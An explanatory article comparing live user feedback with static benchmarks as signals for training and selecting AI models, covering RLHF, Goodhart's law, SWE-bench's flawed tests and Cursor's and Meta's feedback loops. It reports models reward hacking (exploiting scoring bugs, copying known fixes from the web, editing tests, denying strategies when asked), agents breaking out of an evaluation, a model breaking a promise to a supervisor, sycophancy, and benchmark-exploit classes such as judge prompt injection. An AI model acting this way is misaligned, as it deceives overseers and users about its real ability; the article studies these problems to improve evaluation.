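# Live user feedback and static benchmarks as signals for improving AI systems

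## Two ways to score an AI system, and two uses of the score

Developers improve AI systems largely by raising scores. They need a numerical measure of quality both to train a better model and to choose the better of two models. A static benchmark produces a score from a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring procedure, without real users. Live user feedback produces a score from what people say or do in response to a deployed system's output, such as rating an answer, complaining about it, or keeping or discarding an edit.

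Both scores are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review of recent cases, describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence at a task. Most problems with either kind of score arise because a system can improve on the proxy without improving at what it stands for.

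### One coding assistant, scored twice

Suppose a developer wants a benchmark score for an assistant that edits code on request. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task gives the assistant the text of an issue, typically a bug report, and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The assistant writes a patch, which is a list of line changes. The evaluation harness (the software that runs the tasks and computes the score) applies the patch and runs tests stored with the task. Some of these tests failed until the project's own programmers fixed the problem, so they check whether the patch fixes it too. The rest passed both before and after that fix, and they check whether the patch broke anything. Under the official rules, which *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in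 Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) sets out, a patch counts only if it passes every test of both kinds, so a partial fix scores the same as no fix. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that the assistant resolves.

The company Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into a score. The company measures, among other things, whether Composer's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Nobody has written a test for these edits or decided in advance what a correct one looks like. The programmer reads the change, perhaps runs it, and decides whether to keep it.

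The two scores can disagree about the same patch. A patch may pass every stored test and still be so ugly that no programmer would keep it, or a programmer may keep a patch with a bug that nobody will find for a month. Cursor still uses live feedback because a benchmark or simulation leaves out the person using the computer, who is much harder to simulate than the computer itself, according to Jackson and colleagues.

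### Training and selection

Either score can serve as a training signal or a selection signal. Developers use a training signal to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. People use a selection signal to choose which finished version to release, buy or rank higher, without changing the weights.

Cursor does both within one cycle of about five hours. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current Composer, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights, so user feedback is the training signal. It then uses test suites, including its own CursorBench, as the selection signal, and deploys the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The roles can also be reversed, since developers often train on automatic checks of code or mathematics and often select by watching users.

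The standard way to select by watching users is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users or conversations to two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, any difference must be due to the version or to chance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a pipeline that separates training from selection. The developer trains a code-completion model on users' accepts and rejects, then runs an A/B test and deploys the new model only if users accept its suggestions more often. In Cursor's A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits persisted rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. A favourable A/B test doesn't guarantee that a new version is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 had favourable A/B results, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

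### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training on a score, and it repeats three steps. The model produces a response, the response is given a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, works through a simple case. Cursor's Tab model either suggests the programmer's next edit or shows nothing. In the example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold follows from the rewards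 without anyone programming it into the model, and a careless choice of rewards would have produced some other behaviour just as reliably.

The update calculation estimates how the average reward would change if the current model shifted its behaviour slightly. It is valid only for data that the current model produced, called on-policy data (a "policy" is a model's way of choosing what to do). After one update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect data again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab when Jackson and colleagues wrote. For the method to work well, a company therefore has to ship barely tested models to real people many times a day.

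Often no test exists and no user clicks "accept", for instance when the question is which of two explanations is clearer. Having people judge every response during training would be slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict how a person would judge a response, and use its predictions as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard method. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model learns to give each response a number r such that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training then optimizes for the predicted judgement, which is a proxy for human judgement, itself a proxy for quality.

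### Why picking the best picks the errors too

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. A score can mislead even when nobody cheats and no training is involved, though people often take the law as a warning about cheating.

Write the score as a sum:

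score = true value + error

Suppose a developer runs 16 versions of a coding assistant on 100 tasks each and picks the top scorer. Each version would solve exactly half of such tasks in the long run, but luck moves its score on any particular 100 up or down, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 59%. With four versions, the figure is 1.03 standard deviations, and the winner will score about 55%. The winner's lead over 50% is entirely due to luck and grows with the number of versions.

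Real versions do differ, so this example now assumes that their true success rates also vary, with the same standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for this case. If true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a version's lead over the average that is real, on average, is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that share is one half, so the best of 16 scores about 62.5% on average but truly solves about 56%. Selection still improves the true success rate, but by about half as much as the score suggests.

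Hu and Tang measured the effect in a setting where no weights change. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates per round, and kept the best candidate if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. With 16 items to select on, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Most rewrites after the first round did harm, which worsens the problem because some harmful rewrites look like improvements by chance. This happens about one time in six when a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A/B tests suffer from the same winner's curse, because traffic is finite and companies launch the variants that happened to look good. In Hu and Tang's experiments, re-scoring the winner on 64 fresh items removed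 the bias on average, though single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

### When the error is something a model can learn

Random errors only slow progress, because under the rule above a higher score still means a higher true value on average. A constant error doesn't affect which response is chosen, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, because the ranking stays correct if every response gets the same undeserved bonus. The dangerous errors are those that reward something the model can do more of, such as writing longer responses or using words the grader likes. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

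An exploit is a way of raising the score without doing what the score should measure. A model is reward hacking when it learns or uses an exploit because the score rewards it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among the related terms, and cites a stricter definition that requires true performance to fall. The broader usage seems more practical, because a developer who sees a pass rate triple while quality stays the same has a problem even though performance hasn't fallen.

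True performance can fall, though. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure "true" quality cheaply, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model for high scores from the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later declined, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, bell-shaped noise cannot produce that decline, so the smaller models must have had errors of a worse kind. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimising a measure too far may be either useless for the real goal or harmful to it, depending on how common very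 large errors are.

Selection alone can do this damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a reward model corrupted so that, among its top-scoring responses, better ones got lower scores. The more responses best-of-n had to choose from, the more likely it was to pick an overrated one. Training can also make a rare exploit common, and every later user of the model is then exposed to it.

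### Who games the score

Three parties can game a score, and most research concerns one of them, the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them. NIST, the US standards agency, relays a finding that models used internet search to look up the answers to benchmark questions. Cursor gives an example from training, in which a model learns to split code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric rewards doing so.

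The developer wants a good result and chooses, among other things, which versions to test and which numbers to publish. These choices can inflate a score even when the developer acts in good faith. If a team trains for weeks, keeps the version with the highest reward and announces that version's score, the score is inflated by the arithmetic above, in addition to any inflation from what the model learned to exploit.

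Outsiders have more opportunity to influence live feedback than a static benchmark, because any user of the product can give feedback. They take no part in scoring a benchmark, although anyone can post its answers where a model may find them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that some users may give feedback strategically to steer a model towards harmful behaviour.

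Users are also a different source of judgement from the paid annotators whose comparisons train most reward models. Annotators do the work as a job and typically follow the developer's written guidelines. Users follow none. They respond, if at all, with a thumb up or down or by what they do next, and they cost the developer nothing. They also know things an annotator can't, such as whether an edit suits the rest of their code. Against this, Williams and colleagues point to an asymmetry in what the model knows. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so only tricks that work on annotators in general will pay. A user reveals a good deal in the course of a conversation, and a model can learn to treat different users differently. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves are exposed in the same way.)

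Cursor's developers accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when they train on live use, but Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. That depends on the user noticing the exploit. A programmer will notice when a program stops working, but someone who receives a flattering wrong answer may not realize it is wrong. A stored test, meanwhile, catches only what its author thought to check. Comparing the two scores therefore means asking which is harder to game, by whom, and who notices when it happens.

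## How benchmark scores are produced and gamed

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard public measure of how well AI models write code. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to a problem, and kept 500 that looked fair. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. In May, other researchers showed that an agent (a model that works in many steps, using software tools) can also interfere with the scoring.

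### From task to score

Scoring one task takes five steps, and at each step anyone who relies on the score has to take something on trust.

The agent receives the issue text and the old code but doesn't see the tests. Anyone who trusts the score assumes that a competent programmer could learn everything the tests require from the issue text, and that the model has never seen the issue or its fix.

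Next the agent works on the problem. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, describes a setup in which the agent runs a command or edits a file, sees the result, and continues until it finishes or uses up its token budget. The agent works inside a container, a closed-off software environment that holds a copy of the project. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes any project history later than the issue, because the agent could otherwise find the human programmers' fix. If a harness leaves either route open, the score is a valid measure of the agent's ability only if the agent doesn't look up the fix.

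The agent submits its changes to the code. Before testing, the harness restores the official test files in case the agent has edited them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness does not restore all the other files, so anyone reading the score has to trust that the rest of the agent's changes only repair the code.

The harness then runs the tests, and the reader has to trust that they pass every correct repair and fail every wrong one. They may not, because the project's programmers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to make them fair to other solutions.

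Finally, a script reads the test results and computes the percentage of tasks solved. The results come from the same container that holds the agent's change, so they are reliable only if the change didn't alter the reporting. Even then, the percentage depends on the harness as well as the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores for the same models rose significantly. Evaluators also differ in which of the 500 tasks they use. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

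### Answers seen in training

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from 12 open-source projects whose code and release notes are public, and many developers train models on them.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a new option with a specific name, which the issue text did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the name and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, varying its approach over 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement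 for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it anyway. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it did not estimate what their scores would otherwise have been.

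### Tests that misjudge the work

The other half of OpenAI's audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a perfect programmer. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that didn't matter. One set of tests called a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe. For example, one issue described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

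The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks in the audit, all of which were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model without inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

Contamination does the most damage when a test requires a name that no one could guess, because the surest way to pass is to remember the original fix. As scores approached the ceiling, further gains were more likely to come from memory, which is why OpenAI concluded that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it.

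Tests can also accept bad work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and did not know which changes came from an AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

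Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. Still, the study somewhat supports the Cursor developers' view that a person can be harder to satisfy than a test, at least when the person is an expert who reads the code closely.

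When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers found overly lax tests in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found them in 4.1%. A cleaned-up version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October.

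### Harnesses that an agent can influence

Besides tests that misjudge an agent's attempt at a task, a benchmark can have a faulty harness that lets the agent pass without attempting the task. To find out how common such harnesses are, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, an AI coding agent that audits benchmarks. It studies how a benchmark sets up and scores its tasks, searches for eight classes of flaw that the researchers compiled from past incidents, and writes an exploit to prove that the flaws matter. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

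BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on all of them.

The table lists the eight classes of flaw and in how many benchmarks each was a major flaw behind the exploit. Four benchmarks count twice because each had two such flaws.

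| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent shares an environment with the scoring software and can alter it | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The scoring software runs code or data that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer sways an AI model that acts as judge | 0 |
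| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for expected words, which a wrong answer can also contain | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on reports that the agent could have changed | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access | 0 |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to game. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make a score worthless. In SWE-bench Verified, the last of the five steps failed because a submitted change could alter the test results that the script reads. Some of these problems are easy to fix, while others are part of the benchmark's basic design.

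BenchJack could read the benchmark's source code and was instructed to get a high score without doing the work. Wang and colleagues therefore show what an agent could do if it were trying to game the benchmark, but not what models do when asked only to fix a bug.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

Models do cheat without being told to. Wang and colleagues write that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's history. According to them, METR observed in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their evaluations in more than 30% of runs, sometimes by altering software while it ran.

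Training can teach a model this habit quickly. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found after a weekend that one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen 20%, to about 64%. That would have put its model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, write that they suspected reward hacking at once because no other benchmark score had jumped. The cause was again project history that the task environments should not have contained.

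The most detailed recent measurement comes from Cursor, in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read the full record of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the project's history. An agent working on a different benchmark couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because the installed program was newer than the fix. It inferred that the bug had already been fixed and searched for the solution.

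Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the internet almost entirely blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. OpenAI's GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models, so newer models don't always cheat more.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently have passed most of those tasks anyway, either by solving the problem or by remembering the fix from training, which no network restriction can prevent. The 14 points may also include some tasks the model had solved honestly, because the sealed version blocked ordinary web documentation too.

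A few points can decide which model someone chooses. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions but lost by 71.6% to 76.1% in the sealed version. A buyer who wanted a model that could fix bugs no one had fixed before would have picked the wrong one by relying on the first result.

Cheating can leave a benchmark without a usable score. METR (2026) expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts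 attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discards them. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

How often models cheat also depends on how the task is worded, so a rate measured in one setup may not hold in another. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping, and METR believes prompt wording affects its own figures.

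### Siding with the grader

Each of these cases might be a separate trick that a model learned because it worked. It would be more worrying if training taught models a general tendency to aim at whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. METR's investigators reached a conclusion of this sort in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), judging that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

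It is hard to detect whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the user's aims, because both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each comparison, they made two copies of a version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that mentioned neither preference. If each copy uses the style it learned that graders reward, the model is putting the grader's preference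 ahead of the user's.

If the prompt stated the preferences, a capable model might recognise it as a test and respond with whatever it predicts the testers want to see. The researchers therefore left them out of the prompt, though including them would have been much simpler.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader, later versions behaved much like earlier ones. This makes it less likely that they had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

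Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between task completion and honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the opposite. The earliest version's rates were 40% and 24%.

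Another experiment links this tendency to the cheating described above. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to pass by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's choice of style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests, so the cheating model had probably learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

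The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The versions tested also differ from the public o3, which had safety training. If the tendency is general, replacing tests with live feedback might not remove it, because the user would become the grader and the model could learn to pursue the user's approval in the same way.

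### What benchmarks do well

Researchers could find most of these faults because benchmarks can be audited. OpenAI's engineers could compare each task with its tests and identify what was wrong, and BenchJack could search the scoring software for flaws. Benchmarks can also be repeated, so Jain could give the same models the same tasks under two sets of conditions and measure how much open internet access had contributed to their scores. A company that discovers an exploit in its live feedback can't repeat the test in this way, because last month's users have moved on and their conversations would have gone differently with another version of the model.

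Benchmarks also cost less to run than human review. Building a good one is expensive, as the repeated audits by teams of engineers show, but scoring one more model then takes computing time and no human judgement. METR, by contrast, had to recruit maintainers and pay them by the hour to review a few hundred changes. Developers can therefore use benchmarks to test every candidate version, including ones they would never want to release. A version that deletes files or writes insecure code does no harm outside its disposable container, provided that the container isolates it.

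Benchmark scores are still informative despite these faults. METR says it does not claim that its maintainers' verdicts make benchmarks uninformative, and it recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. Opus 4.8 still solved 73% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks when the obvious ways of getting the answer were blocked.

When a benchmark scores an agent by running tests, the agent can't raise its score by boasting about its work or praising the person who asked. Benchmarks that use an AI model as the judge are less protected from this, because the agent's words can sway a judge that reads them.

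## How users' reactions are turned into a reward

A benchmark's tests either pass or fail, but developers have to decide what number to assign to each user reaction. Users click on things, delete lines, send irritated messages and, most of the time, give no sign of what they think. Feedback is explicit when a user deliberately rates a response, and implicit when the developer infers an opinion from something the user did for another reason.

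### What a reaction can mean

Each of the common reactions has an obvious reading and at least one other.

| Reaction | Obvious reading | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, heart emoji | The response was good | The user was saying goodbye, or was pleased that the model broke a rule |
| Star rating | How good the response was | How strict this user is with stars |
| Accepting a suggestion | The suggestion was right | It was close enough to fix by hand |
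| Keeping an edit | The code works | Nobody has read it closely |
| Reverting an edit | The code was bad | The user changed their mind about the feature |
| Asking for changes | The response fell short | The user is working out what they want |
| Coming back another day | The product is useful | The user's employer pays for it |
| No reaction | The user was indifferent | Almost anything |

Kept edits look like the best of these signals for a coding product, because programmers have to work with the code they keep. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project). The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code. Baumann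 and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean the code was better or that programmers checked it less.

The developer also has to choose how long an edit must last before it counts. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts the characters still in place after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines for at least five months to see whether people modify agents' code sooner than human code. For code by the agent Devin, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed earlier modification when every line was treated as independent. Only three did once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, no more than shuffled labels would produce. A difference in how long code lasts can therefore come entirely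 from the method of counting.

Requests for changes are just as ambiguous. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, yet an AI rater gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The complaint rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of whether the work got done. Comparing complaint rates between two randomly assigned groups is more informative, because both groups have the same habits.

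Users' reactions also depend on parts of the product other than the model. In one experiment, the Copilot team kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions a second time, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. The team doesn't rely on any single measure because showing more suggestions, for example, can increase both acceptances and interruptions. It releases a new version only if it achieves the intended improvement without significantly worsening any of a list of other measures.

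### Cursor's loop

Turning behaviour into a reward requires an explicit rule. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded how long staff testers waited before switching away from a bug-finding tool, then penalised the model for each delay according to the share of testers who would have left by then. When they trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become fast but shallow, so they trained for accuracy first and added the penalty later.

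Cursor's reward rule for Composer combines several user reactions, and the company applies it to new data in each training cycle of about five hours. Jackson and colleagues call the method real-time RL (reinforcement learning). The cycle can be this short because most interactions are brief and users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between check-ins, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work.

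The short cycle keeps the data fresh, which the update calculation requires. Stale data also make it easier for training to push a change too far. Suppose an old version of the model wrote too few comments in its code, and users tended to keep the edits that had some. Training on those reactions pushes the model to write more comments, even after it writes enough, because the old data contain no reactions to code with too many.

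Even fresh data are noisy, since users sometimes keep bad edits and delete good ones. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many reactions, because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Successive versions of Composer are hours apart and probably differ very little, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make any progress.

In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted slightly more often and users complained slightly less, but the delay before a response also fell by 10.3%. This makes the other two results harder to interpret, because people may complain less about a quick assistant even if its code is no better. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for any of these results.

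Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so it has far more reactions to learn from. According to Jackson and colleagues, the version trained on accepts and rejects made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers a lot, because they have fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, but it isn't the same as writing better code.

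In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that users finally left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the text before and after the cursor, then waits until the user moves on. Another AI model trims whatever code is now between those two pieces of text to a suitable length, and the result becomes the example to imitate. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues describe their measures as "un-gamifiable", although a model could raise its acceptance rate just by staying silent when unsure. That explanation is less likely here because their other measure, AI's share of all the code written, also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

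Cursor could avoid testing new versions on its customers by training with simulated users, which are models that play the part of a programmer. Jackson and colleagues consider this research promising but prefer real people, because any error in the simulation becomes an error in what Composer learns. RLinf faced this problem when it reproduced the Tab method without enough real users and had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. Only feedback from real users could show whether the small model had become that good at completing code or had just learned to write completions that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

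### Meta's model of what users love

Cursor gets fresh data by constantly releasing new versions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used stored reactions instead. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart emoji, or Love reaction, to a message. The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use of the product. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often.

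Only about 0.1% of messages receive a Love reaction. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had one. Finding those 100,000 Love reactions at the natural rate takes about 100 million messages. They then trained a classifier, based on a small Llama model, to estimate the probability of a Love reaction from a response and up to ten turns of conversation. Because Love reactions are about a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, the estimates are much too high. An estimate of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This doesn't change which response ranks higher, so the classifier can still serve as a reward model.

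An annotator compares two responses, but a heart applies to only one. It may also reflect an earlier message or the user's good mood. To test how much the missing comparison matters, Han and colleagues removed one response from each pair in a public dataset of annotators' comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response. The Love classifier scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time on newer conversations outside its training data.

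Meta also wanted to predict how users would react to a new model before releasing it. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would help a company reject bad versions before release.

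However, the classifier reflects what people liked in the responses of earlier models, and new reactions don't change it until someone retrains it. Love reactions are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the classifier was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues warn that slower signals, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict. The ten versions in the test were also not directly optimised for Love reactions, so the 0.95 doesn't apply to a model trained to score well. When Meta trained models on the classifier's scores, one began to say "bye" far too often.

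### Why rare reactions need huge samples

Suppose a company runs an A/B test of two versions of its chatbot, with a million prompts for each. If 0.1% of responses get a heart, the old version will collect about 1,000. Chance typically moves such a count by about its square root, or 32, and the difference between two such counts by about √(1,000 + 1,000) ≈ 45. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so the new version would have to gain or lose about 1.96 × 45 ≈ 88 hearts. Two million responses are therefore barely enough to detect a 9% change.

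More generally, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting a relative change d in a reaction with base rate p needs about this many prompts in each arm:

n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

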